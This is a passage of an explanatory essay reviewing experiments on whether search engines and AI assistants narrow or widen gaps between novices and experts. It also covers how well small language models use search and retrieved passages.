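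The first task was to learn about endometriosis, and the two groups did almost equally well, scoring 3.9 and 3.5 out of 4. The second was to decide whether an 83-year-old woman who had suffered a stroke and several falls should take a drug to prevent blood clots. The medical group averaged 0.85 out of 1 and the computer scientists 0.1. The third was to diagnose a man with abdominal pain from his medical history and scan results. Nine of the ten medical students and residents, but none of the computer scientists, correctly said that part of his spleen had lost its blood supply. As with the genetics questions, novices could look up a subject but struggled to apply what they found to a case.

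With only 20 people, the exact figures mean little, although a difference of nine to zero is hard to attribute to chance. The larger problem is that nobody attempted the tasks without the internet, so the medical group may have recognised the spleen condition before searching. The computer scientists' advantage in searching is also doubtful, because people are poor judges of their own search skill. In both of Siebenhaar and Alpers's experiments, people's ratings of their ability to find health information online were unrelated to how accurately they answered.

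In one trivia experiment, people answered questions on two topics from memory and then searched the web for the answers. Those who knew more about a topic were better at finding answers on it, even to questions they had been unable to answer from memory, so their knowledge improved the search itself. *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior* (White, Dumais and Teevan, 2009) likewise cites earlier research showing that experts use different search strategies and more often find what they want.

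Knowledge can help at each step of a search, starting with the choice of words. The medical students in Toulouse added more medical terms of their own when they looked up endometriosis. Most of these were names of organisations whose websites they already knew, such as an association of gynaecologists, so knowing the right word partly meant knowing where to look. On the other two tasks, the groups did not differ significantly in the terms they added. *Exploiting knowledge in the head and knowledge in the social web* reports that experts found more specialised information than novices because they came up with more of their own keywords. In the trivia experiment, people who knew more about a topic typed shorter queries.

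The next step is choosing which results to trust. Chevalier and Dosso found that the medical students relied more on hospital websites, while the computer scientists more often used sites that no medical body had checked. Neither group made much use of research databases. The medical students mostly returned to sources they knew, which is quick and usually safe but depends on having learned about those sources beforehand.

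Then the searcher has to understand the page. The man's scan had found two "splenic hypodensities", patches of the spleen that look darker than the rest. To make the diagnosis, someone had to connect these with his pain and a blood disorder in his history. Each term was easy to look up, but the definitions did not explain how the terms were related. Some people have even more basic difficulties. *Internet Usage by Low-Literacy Adults Seeking Health Information* describes people with limited reading skills who were happy with their searches, although the researchers watching them judged the searches to be poor.

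Finally, a searcher has to decide when to stop. In the trivia experiment, people who knew more about the topic spent less time on each page and gave up sooner on unpromising lines of search. The computer scientists in Toulouse spent an average of 18 minutes on the diagnosis, compared with 12 for the medical group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the computer scientists did not fail for lack of time or effort.

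### Knowledge, education and intelligence

The parenting website Screenwise cites a study of adults in Germany for its claim that children who start with more knowledge learn much more from the same amount of search time. The website mentions further down the page that the research was not about children. In that study, *The Knowledge Gap in a High-Choice Media Environment*, Ulloa, Leonard and colleagues (2026) randomly chose some participants to receive encouragement or money for looking up three political topics: child support, the switch to renewable energy and the legalisation of cannabis. Software in the participants' browsers recorded what they did.

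The incentives evened out how much people searched but not how much they learned. The gains were concentrated among participants who had more education or already knew more about politics. This is the best evidence that searching can widen a knowledge gap between people, and it comes from people using the web in their ordinary surroundings. Ulloa and colleagues say it gives "some support" to the idea. Better-educated participants also seemed to find their way through search results more effectively, but the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the study's findings, so it needs a separate test.

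Research on news suggests something similar. *Tracing Knowledge Gaps (2025)* combined surveys with records of what people in Switzerland and Germany read online early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Less educated people came across less news about the virus, but they learned at least as much as more educated people from the news they did see. If that also holds for political topics, the less educated participants in the search experiment may have had more trouble finding good pages than understanding them. Better search results might then narrow the gap without anyone first becoming more knowledgeable.

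Education is not the same as intelligence, however. People with more education tend to know more, read better and have more practice with this kind of task, and any of these could explain why they learned more. Hardly any of the research on search engines measures general reasoning ability, so it can't show directly whether they help intelligent people more than unintelligent ones. It does show that intelligence is often not enough. Half of the computer scientists in Toulouse were doctoral students, who are presumably good at reasoning, and with a search engine and unlimited time they still got none of the diagnoses right. In the genetics experiment, both the novices and the experts were university students. The differences within these two experiments mostly reflect knowledge of the subject, which people learn, rather than general ability.

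### Feeling more knowledgeable

Searching can also lead people to overestimate what they know. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reported nine experiments on this effect. According to PsyPost's *searching the internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge*, people first rated how well they could explain things such as how a zip works. Some then looked up the explanation online, while others were told not to. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on other subjects. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even though they had learned nothing about those subjects from searching.

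Other researchers have found the effect too. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, ran eight experiments with 1,917 people and concluded that people who use Google have trouble telling what they know from what they have just found. According to the British Psychological Society's account of this work, the effect depended on difficulty, with moderately hard questions leaving people who had used Google more confident in their own memory and intelligence. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations felt more able to explain things than people who only read the same explanations. But people who saw a list of search results before reading, without searching, were just as confident as the searchers, apparently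 because the short previews in the list made the explanations feel familiar.

The effect is not reliable, though. Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence that searching changes what people think they know. In another experiment, with 184 people, those who used the internet overestimated how well they could answer the questions they were working on, but not how well they could answer later, unrelated questions. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, had 166 people write explanations and predict their quality on a seven-point scale. People overestimated their explanations by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it, a small difference. They judged themselves more accurately once they knew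 how the researchers would score the answers.

*Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments* (Flanagin and Lew, 2022) reports mixed results from three experiments on trivia questions. In the first, with 178 people, those who searched straight away expected to score 73% on a future quiz without a search engine. Those who first had to type their own answer, or admit they had none, expected 62%. Typing an answer may have shown them how much they did not know. In the second experiment, all 266 people typed their own answers before some of them searched. Searching made people rate their memory more highly, but it no longer significantly changed the score they expected on a future quiz. In the third, with 472 people, the lower-scoring half overestimated how they compared with others, whether or not they had searched.

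People's own impressions are therefore poor evidence that a search engine has made them more capable. When a search engine supplies the answer, it substitutes for the user's knowledge, but the user may remember having known the answer all along. In *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo ran five experiments in which people studied for a quiz by either searching for information or receiving the same information directly. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material.

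Misplaced confidence also affects the decision to stop searching. Lau and Coiera's students were confident in 55% of their wrong answers before they searched and 82% afterwards. The number of confident wrong answers fell from 199 to 137, because there were far fewer wrong answers after the search. But the students who were still wrong had less reason to keep looking.

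## Do AI assistants widen or narrow the gaps between people?

A search engine returns pages that its user still has to read and apply. An AI assistant, a language model used through a chat window, can write the finished answer, so users can choose how much of the work to leave to it. In most experiments so far, assistants have helped weaker performers more than stronger ones, narrowing the gap between them. Stronger performers have gained more in a few kinds of work, such as running a business or debating aloud, where people can't simply hand in what the assistant wrote.

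### A business problem in Argentina

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from late 2025 in which 1,174 adults in Argentina were asked to answer an email from an imaginary boss. The email concerned a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home-appliance shop, and the reply had to answer three questions about the problem and propose a solution. An attached report with text, a figure and a table contained all the information they needed. The task was designed to require reading, reasoning and writing but no specialist knowledge, and participants could earn up to about $18 for a good answer. About half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

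The researchers compared 654 people who had completed more than half of a university or other post-school course with 520 people who had less education. They set the average score of the less educated people without an assistant at zero, and measured all scores in units of that group's standard deviation, which reflects how widely its scores varied.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
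| Score without the assistant | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Score with the assistant | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Gain from the assistant | 1.242 | 0.834 | |
| Found the root cause without the assistant | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the root cause with the assistant | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |

The assistant closed three-quarters of the gap, and less educated people with it did much better than more educated people without it. The remaining gap of 0.139 was not statistically significant; the true gap could be zero or as large as about 0.3.

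Without the assistant, 50.5% of the less educated group and 35.3% of the more educated group missed the root cause. The assistant reduced these failures by similar shares, 69% and 66%. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed because less educated people had more failures to fix, as novices did when they looked up facts with a search engine.

A language model graded the experiment's answers, but two students who regraded a tenth of them by hand agreed with it closely. About a third of the eligible people dropped out, but at similar rates with and without the assistant. By the paper's estimate, 13% of the people who were supposed to work alone used AI anyway, so the true effect of using an assistant is probably somewhat larger than the measured one.

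Education is also only a rough guide to ability. *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that computers widened the gap between more and less educated people but narrowed the gap between people with more and less cognitive ability. An AI assistant could also affect the two gaps differently, and the Argentine experiment measured only the education gap.

### What people asked the assistant to do

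Cruces and colleagues used a language model to classify the conversations of the 471 people who used the assistant. The two education groups relied on it about equally, with people in both sending about three messages on average and asking for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. The more educated gave somewhat more detailed instructions about how to think through the problem, and 22% of them split the work into planned steps, compared with 14% of the less educated. They were also less likely to submit the assistant's text as their whole answer, though 60% still did, compared with 70% of the less educated.

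These differences in tool-use skill could explain any remaining gap. But people's scores were tied much more closely to how much of the task they asked about, which accounted for 42% of the variation, than to how detailed their instructions about thinking were, which accounted for about 10%. These are correlations, so people who asked about more of the task may also have differed in other ways. Among people who asked for a lot of help, those who spent more time than average did not score measurably better. They scored 1.88, compared with 1.97 for those who spent less time, a difference that could easily be chance.

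This is substitution. It worked so well partly because the researchers had already loaded the report into the assistant, so even a vague question could get a useful reply.

After everyone had finished, the researchers took the assistant away and asked questions about the same problem. More educated people scored 0.200 standard deviations higher than less educated people among those who had had access to the assistant, and 0.300 higher among those who had not. The difference between these gaps was not statistically significant. The assistant therefore narrowed the gap in the answers people submitted much more than the gap in what they could explain by themselves.

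### Most experiments point the same way

Other experiments compared people within a single occupation. According to Cruces and colleagues, an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer support agents solve 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30% to 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, those who started in the lower half improved by about 43% and those in the upper half by 17%.

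*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies that compared stronger and weaker workers. The gap between them narrowed in seven studies, which covered advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. It widened in the other three, which covered investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

A count of seven to three partly reflects which tasks researchers chose. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a broader review, found that over 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Novices tended to gain more on these, but the results for complex tasks were mixed. The review also warned that novices' gains may come from "passive pasting", which means submitting the AI's output unchanged. Their work would still improve, but the improvement would be weak evidence of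 their own ability.

### When stronger people gained more

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 people who ran small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food joints and poultry farms. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and the other half received a business guide, which almost nobody used. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions.

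On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that it made businesses that were already doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those already doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. Struggling owners were especially likely to take generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, which can easily lose money. Successful owners chose suggestions that suited their business, such as a new car-wash detergent or another source of power during blackouts. The analysis of the advice was exploratory, so this explanation is less certain than the difference in results.

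The struggling owners therefore received both good and bad advice and could not tell which was which. Among doctors searching the research literature, the most knowledgeable had the most to lose, but in Kenya the owners who lost money seem to have been the worst at judging suggestions.

AI also favoured the stronger participants in debating. *When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) reports an experiment with 142 students at two Spanish universities in spring 2023. After a first round without AI, a randomly chosen half received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and used it to prepare for later debates, while the others could use the ordinary internet. Three experienced judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored a recording of each debate.

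Students who were in the top half in the first round scored 0.47 standard deviations higher with ChatGPT than without it. Those in the bottom half did not benefit. ChatGPT helped weaker students present their position more clearly, but not choose better arguments or refute their opponents. Both groups were small and the students used an early version of ChatGPT, so the exact size of the effect means little.

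Roldán-Monés suggests that weaker people gain most when they can copy the assistant's answer and stronger people gain most when they can't. The customer support agents pasted in an automatic answer more than 80% of the time, whereas a debater has to speak without the assistant and respond to arguments nobody could predict. The Kenyan results also fit this explanation fairly well, since a business owner can copy a suggestion into a message but still has to decide whether to act on it.

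Software is harder to fit into this pattern, because programmers can paste in code. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code. To give it pairs to compare, they had one language model describe functions written by people and another write new functions from the descriptions. They applied the program to millions of contributions to public software projects and compared each developer's output at times of heavier and lighter AI use.

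Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, in the final results, less experienced developers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet the productivity gains went mainly to the experienced. However, developers chose when to use AI, and Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not ideal for establishing cause and effect. They also measured output by the number of contributions, not their quality. Cruces and colleagues summarise three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers, which found larger gains among the less experienced. The randomised results are better evidence of how an assistant affects someone who receives one, though they may not cover the same kind of work.

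### Skill with the assistant

An experiment at Texas A&M University tried to separate knowledge of a subject from skill at using an AI assistant. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students, most of them engineers, to spend three days studying how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the others could use anything except a language model. All of them then took an exam without an assistant, so the experiment measured what they had learned rather than what they could produce with help.

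The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%. Students with higher grades or more prior knowledge of the subject did not gain significantly more from ChatGPT. Students who were better at writing requests to the model and checking its answers did gain more. Beginners with this skill gained the most, and those without it gained much less. In the worked model of tools, a skilled beginner is a user with a low *k* (prior knowledge) and a high *s* (skill with the tool), who has the most to gain.

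This would strongly support the model if it were clear how the researchers measured the skill. They list it among the survey's self-ratings, but elsewhere write that they inferred it from what students did and never asked students to rate it. If students did rate themselves, their scores may partly reflect confidence. Also, 20 students without ChatGPT dropped out, compared with 9 who had it, so the students who finished in the two groups may have differed in motivation.

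The experiment also gave some beginners a list of topics to study in a suggested order. They averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who had ChatGPT alone, and their scores were less spread out. Studying for an extra hour a day made no difference. Beginners who were least skilled with the assistant seemed to benefit most from the list, although the evidence for this was weak. A simple list can therefore make up for some of the tool-use skill that beginners lack.

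### A job with two tasks

Benzell and Myers explain the conflicting results without assuming that anyone is better or worse at using AI. In their model, a job consists of several tasks, and each person has a certain skill at each. A person does a task personally or hands it over to a machine, whichever gives the better result. In a simple version with two tasks, a person's output is

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

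Because the skills multiply each other, a person who is bad at one task gets little benefit from being good at the other. For example, a brilliant analysis is of little use if nobody can understand the report.

Suppose Ana and Ben both write market reports. Ana scores 16 at analysis and 1 at writing, while Ben scores 1 and 9. A machine is equally skilled at both tasks, and its score gradually rises from 1 to 16.

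| Machine's skill at each task | Ana's output | Ben's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(16 × 1) = 4 | √(1 × 9) = 3 | 1 |
| 4 | √(16 × 4) = 8 | √(4 × 9) = 6 | 2 |
| 9 | √(16 × 9) = 12 | √(9 × 9) = 9 | 3 |
| 16 | √(16 × 16) = 16 | √(16 × 16) = 16 | 0 |

At first, Ana and Ben each hand over only the task they are bad at. When the machine's skill rises from 1 to 4, both outputs double. Ana gains 4 and Ben gains 3, because Ana has a stronger skill for the machine to complement. The machine multiplies what each can do here, so the gap between them widens in points, but the ratio of their outputs stays the same.

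Once its skill passes 9, the machine is better than Ben at writing as well as analysis. Ben hands over both tasks, so his output is exactly the machine's, while Ana still does the analysis herself. The gap between them now shrinks as the machine improves, and disappears when the machine catches up with Ana at analysis. By improving, the machine has gone from amplifying their skills to replacing them.

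The opposite can happen if one person is better at both tasks and the machine can do only one. Suppose Carla's skills at the two tasks are 4 and 9, Dan's are 1 and 4, and the machine does the first task. Carla starts with an output of 6 and Dan with 2, a gap of 4. As the machine improves to 4, Dan uses it and Carla has no reason to, so the gap falls to 2. After that, both use it, and Carla benefits more because Carla is better at the second task. The gap is 3 when the machine reaches 9, 4 when it reaches 16, and 5 when it reaches 25.

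An experiment would therefore show the machine narrowing the gap between Carla and Dan if it were tested at 4, and widening the gap if it were tested at 25. Neither result would show the machine's general effect. Benzell and Myers conclude that researchers need to measure each person's skill at each task and compare it with the machine's, instead of sorting people into strong and weak.

Which pattern is more common depends on whether people who are good at one task also tend to be good at the other. In American data on 1,618 people, scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, a college entrance test, had a correlation of 0.61, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Social and manual skills, by contrast, are negatively correlated in several studies. Even skills that are positively correlated in the population can be negatively correlated within a company. If a company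 hires people who are about equally productive overall, those who are better at one part of the job will tend to be worse at another.

Benzell and Myers suggest that most experiments have found narrowing gaps because people who are good at one kind of mental work are usually good at others, and the machines of the time were better than the worst workers but not the best. If so, gaps may widen again as machines overtake the best workers at some tasks and leave people to do the rest. The gaps would disappear for good only if machines took over every task in which people differ. The experiments described here used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, which later models have far surpassed, so their results may not hold for today's assistants.

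The model also assumes that people know when the machine is better than they are and use it only then, so in the model a machine can never make anyone's work worse. The struggling businesses in Kenya are a counterexample, and Benzell and Myers acknowledge that their model leaves out skill in using the technology.

### When the assistant is better than its user

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had tested people alone, an AI system alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. If people knew exactly when to trust the AI, the two together would always do at least as well as the better of them alone.

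Combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

People may have done poorly on the hotel reviews because they couldn't tell when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. Suppose they accepted its verdict on 78% of the reviews, chosen at random, and used their own judgement on the rest. Their accuracy would be 0.78 × 73% + 0.22 × 55%, or about 69%. A random mixture like this always falls between the AI's accuracy and people's own, so it could not have produced the 90% in the bird experiment. People there must often have recognised when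 the AI was right and when it was wrong. Those who know a subject well enough to beat the AI are presumably also better at spotting its mistakes.

The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and many tested systems that gave a verdict for a person to accept or reject. People and AI together did better at creating things such as text than at making decisions. The results therefore apply less directly to someone who asks a chatbot for a draft.

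In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. The models alone chose the right kind of care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

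About half of the loss happened before the models answered, because people often gave the models only some of the symptoms. The models' answers still included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, and the other half of the loss happened when people failed to pick it out or remember it. The answers often listed several possible conditions, and people with no medical training had little basis for choosing among them.

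In Argentina, by contrast, the assistant already had the whole report, and people could submit its answer unchanged. Both experiments gave ordinary people a capable assistant, but in the medical one they also had to pass on the relevant facts and recognise the right answer. A better-designed assistant could do some of this for them, for instance by asking about missing symptoms and naming a single most likely condition.

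### Is an assistant a multiplier?

An assistant multiplies its user's ability only when the user contributes something the assistant can't do as well and the result depends on both contributions. This happens when the assistant does Ana's writing and leaves the analysis to her. The debaters nearly meet these conditions, since ChatGPT supplied material that only the better speakers could turn into a winning argument.

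When the assistant can do the whole task, the user's ability matters much less, and people with little ability can do nearly as well as the assistant. The experiment in Argentina came close to this case. If the assistant had simply multiplied each user's ability, the gap in points would have widened there. Users may do worse than the assistant if they withhold information or overrule it, so more user involvement does not always improve the result.

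This weakens the argument that a tool can do nothing for an unintelligent machine. A machine can easily pass on a complete question and copy the reply, which many people in the medical experiment failed to do. A program with no medical knowledge that pasted each description into one of the models and printed the answer would have named a relevant condition more than two and a half times as often as the people did.

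## What does a search engine do for a weak language model?

A search engine can make a small language model slightly worse or help it answer many more questions, depending mainly on whether the model has learned to use it. Experiments on small models are the most direct test of the claim that tools leave an unintelligent machine unintelligent, because a small model may know almost nothing and struggle to follow instructions. The people in experiments on search engines and AI assistants were all intelligent.

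### The search loop

*Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model with 32 billion parameters answered a question about which country the director of the film *The Great Silence* was born in. The model first wrote a query asking who directed the film. The harness ran the search and added the result, Sergio Corbucci, to the model's input. The model then asked where Corbucci was born, read that it was Italy, and gave that as its answer. It could not have written the second query at the start, because it got the name from the first search.

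A model with 1.7 billion parameters first wrote that it should search for the director, but never ran a search. It wrote that it remembered the director as Sergio Leone, then questioned this, and eventually concluded that the name Sergio Corbucci sounded Spanish.

To complete the search loop, a model has to identify what information it lacks, write a query in the exact format the harness requires, pick out the relevant part of the results, decide whether to search again, and finish with an answer. A mistake at any step usually ruins the result. If the steps are independent and a model gets each one right half the time, it gets through all five only 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it gets through 77% of the time. Steady improvement in the steps can therefore look like a new ability appearing suddenly.

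### Toolformer and the question of size

An early experiment seemed to show that a model needs a minimum size before tools help it. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to teach a model to use tools without having people write thousands of examples. They had the model insert possible tool requests into ordinary web text, such as a question about the length of the Nile just before the text gave the figure. A program carried out each request and kept it only if the result made the next words easier for the model to predict. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the useful requests left in.

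The resulting model, Toolformer, had 6.7 billion parameters. On three sets of factual questions, access to a Wikipedia search engine raised its scores from 18.9% to 26.3%, from 12.6% to 17.7%, and from 46.7% to 48.8%. GPT-3, which is 26 times larger, scored higher on all three sets without any tools. Toolformer could make only one request per question, so it could not reword a search that failed.

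Schick and colleagues gave four smaller models the same training, with a calculator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search engine. Models below about 775 million parameters did about as well without the calculator or the question-answering system as with them, which seems to support the claim that tools only amplify intelligence. The search engine helped even these models, and the researchers suggested this was because it was comparatively easy to use.

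Zhang, Yan and colleagues likewise describe tool use in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* as an ability that appears abruptly and that the usual formulas relating model size to performance fail to predict. The arithmetic of the five steps is one possible reason. Newer models with 500 or 600 million parameters have learned to search well, so 775 million is not a fixed minimum.

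### Giving models the answer

Even a perfect search engine doesn't help a model that can't read the results. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested this by giving four models passages that contained the answer. The models had between 360 million and 7 billion parameters and no special training in using search results. Pandey first asked each model the questions without passages, to separate the answers it already knew from those it didn't. A second test used ordinary retrieval, which fetched passages that best matched the question, whether or not they contained the answer.

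| | 360 million | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered without passages | 1.3% | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Unknown answers gained, ordinary retrieval | 0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown answers gained, passages with the answer | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known answers lost, ordinary retrieval | 100% | 64.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| Known answers lost, passages with the answer | 100% | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% |

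Even with the answer in front of it, the largest of the four models found only 14.6% of the answers it hadn't known, and the smallest found none. The models also lost between 42% and 100% of the answers they had known. (The 100% is for the smallest model, which had known only 11 answers.)

Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how many answers a model has to gain and how many it has to lose. With ordinary retrieval, the change for the 7-billion-parameter model was

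0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3 percentage points

In the worked model of tools, this language model is a user that knows 18.5% of the answers without retrieval (*k* = 0.185). Retrieval corrects 8% of the answers it would have got wrong (*rs* = 0.08) and spoils 51.2% of those it would have got right (*d* = 0.512). At these rates, retrieval would help only a model that knew less than 13.5% of the answers. When the retrieved passages always contained the answer, the loss became a gain of 4.2 points.

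Most of the wrong answers were unrelated to the passage. When Pandey asked the 3-billion-parameter model which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, its answer was that Jutland is a large body of water. When asked who directed *Schindler's List*, its answer was Liam Neeson, who starred in it. Telling this model to use the passages only if they helped made almost no difference. In a smaller test with ordinary retrieval, it scored 12.5% with this instruction, 12.0% without it, and 19.5% with no passages.

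These results probably make small models look worse at reading than they are. Pandey counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer almost word for word, so a model that gave the correct date of the Eiffel Tower in a full sentence got no credit. More lenient scoring raises the 14.6% to about 21%. A program also chose the passages by searching for the answer's text, and a passage can contain the word "Denmark" without mentioning Jutland. Refusing to answer from such a passage would be sensible, and refusals made up 24% of the largest model's failures. However, leaving out the least relevant 15% of passages hardly changed the results.

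The loss of known answers is also hard to interpret. Pandey counted an answer as known if the model got it right once, so some were probably lucky guesses that any change in the wording of the request would have lost. The experiment on doctors who searched the research literature allowed for this by having them answer some questions twice without searching, but Pandey had no such comparison. The net loss of 3 points doesn't have this problem because it is the difference between two total scores.

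The models were compressed to store each parameter in four bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. A fifth model, with 8 billion parameters and no compression, also did worse with ordinary retrieval, dropping from 24.0% to 17.5%, but Pandey didn't test it with passages that always contained the answer. The collection covered only about 2% of Wikipedia, so ordinary retrieval put the answer among its top five passages for just 16% of the questions. A better search engine would probably do less harm.

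### What training adds and what search adds

Qwen2.5-3B, the 3-billion-parameter model in Pandey's experiment, did much better in another study, even though its passages came from an ordinary search and weren't guaranteed to contain the answer. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave it the three best-matching passages from the whole of Wikipedia, without further training. Its score rose from 8.1% to 31.7% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and from 13.2% to 24.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one fact. Pandey drew questions from the same two sets, but the model scored only about 18.5% overall, calculated from Pandey's figures, when every question came with a passage containing the answer. The compression, the choice of passages and the wording of the instructions could all have contributed to the difference.

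Lin and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning, which makes it possible to separate the effects of training and search. They trained one version of each model to answer from memory and another to write its own queries, with up to three searches per question. The table gives average scores on seven sets of questions.

| Model | Without search | With search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
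| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 11.4% | 25.7% | 14.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 23.1% | 38.1% | 15.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 16.9% | 23.4% | 6.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | 29.6% | 40.7% | 11.1 points |

Search helped both models even without training, adding 14.3 points for Qwen and 6.5 for Llama. Training alone added 11.7 points for Qwen and 12.7 for Llama. With both, Qwen gained 26.7 points, close to the sum of the separate gains, 26.0. Training made search considerably more useful for Llama, which gained 23.8 points with both, compared with a sum of 19.2.

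Some of the gain from training has little to do with search. Telling the untrained Qwen model to reason before answering raised its score without search from 11.4% to 19.1%, so training may mostly have taught it to do this reliably. The trained models could also search several times, while the untrained ones got a single set of passages. Some of the trained models' extra gain from search may come from these additional searches rather than greater skill.

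Search also lowered the score in one case, which the averages don't show. On questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require combining facts from several articles, adding passages cut the untrained Llama model's score from 16.2% to 8.3%. After the model was trained to search, it scored 34.8%. A single search for the whole question often doesn't help when the answer depends on a name the model hasn't found yet.

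### Guessing instead of searching

Liu and colleagues found that weaker models searched less. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model searched 1.72 times per question on average, compared with 3.02 times for the 32-billion-parameter model. The small model often made up an answer instead of searching, and sometimes it tried to search but got the format wrong, so the harness didn't detect the query.

The usual remedy is to train the small model to imitate the large one's successful searches. This raised its score on Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, only from 50.6 to 53.2 out of 100, with credit for partly right answers. The large model often skipped a search because it already knew the fact. The small model learned to skip the same searches even though it didn't know the facts.

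Liu and colleagues therefore told the large model to act as if it knew nothing about the world, and kept only the examples in which it had looked everything up. After training on these, the small model scored 70.6 on Bamboogle, close to the large model's 73.1. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, but the small model also improved on HotpotQA, from 47.9 to 57.6, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 44.1 to 58.5. On BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder test of searching, the new examples made no difference, and the small model still scored about 10, half the large model's score.

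The small model did better when it searched for every query, because its confidence was a poor guide to whether its memory was reliable. Liu and colleagues estimated that confidence from the model's internal activity and had it answer from memory on the 5% of queries where confidence was highest. This lowered its score by 4.8 points after one type of training and 9.0 after another. The large model lost only 0.3 points.

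Small models can learn to decide better when to search. Lin and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter models to judge whether they could answer from memory, which cut searches by more than a third. The models still scored about 2 points lower than versions that searched almost every time. For a model that knows little, an important part of using tools well is therefore the simple habit of searching, which it can learn without knowing much about a subject.

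### Is finding or reading the bottleneck?

Pandey concluded that small models are held back because they can't use the passages they receive, while Liu and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is finding the right passages. The two experiments gave the small model different tasks. Pandey's models didn't write any queries, so they could fail only at reading. Liu and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model condense all search results into one to three sentences, so their small model had very little to read.

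The main evidence that finding information is the bottleneck is also weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues' small model scored 47.9% when it searched for itself and 74.7% when it was given evidence that the large model had collected. But the two scores come from different sets of questions. The higher score covers only questions that the large model had answered correctly, which were probably easier and certainly had an answer in the evidence. The questions for the lower score weren't selected this way.

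Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma (2025), in *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?*, measured both abilities in the same model of only 500 million parameters. They tested finding by checking whether the results of the model's first query contained the answer. They tested reading by giving the model a passage that people had marked as containing the answer and making it reply immediately. Every row of the table except the last is for Natural Questions.

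| | Untrained | After reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a passage with the answer | 0.4% | 71.1% | 68.2% |
| Read the answer from the right passage | 38.6% | 54.7% | 56.5% |
| Answered correctly when working alone | 0.4% | 30.6% | 37.8% |
| Average on seven sets of questions | 0.6% | 23.8% | 32.9% |

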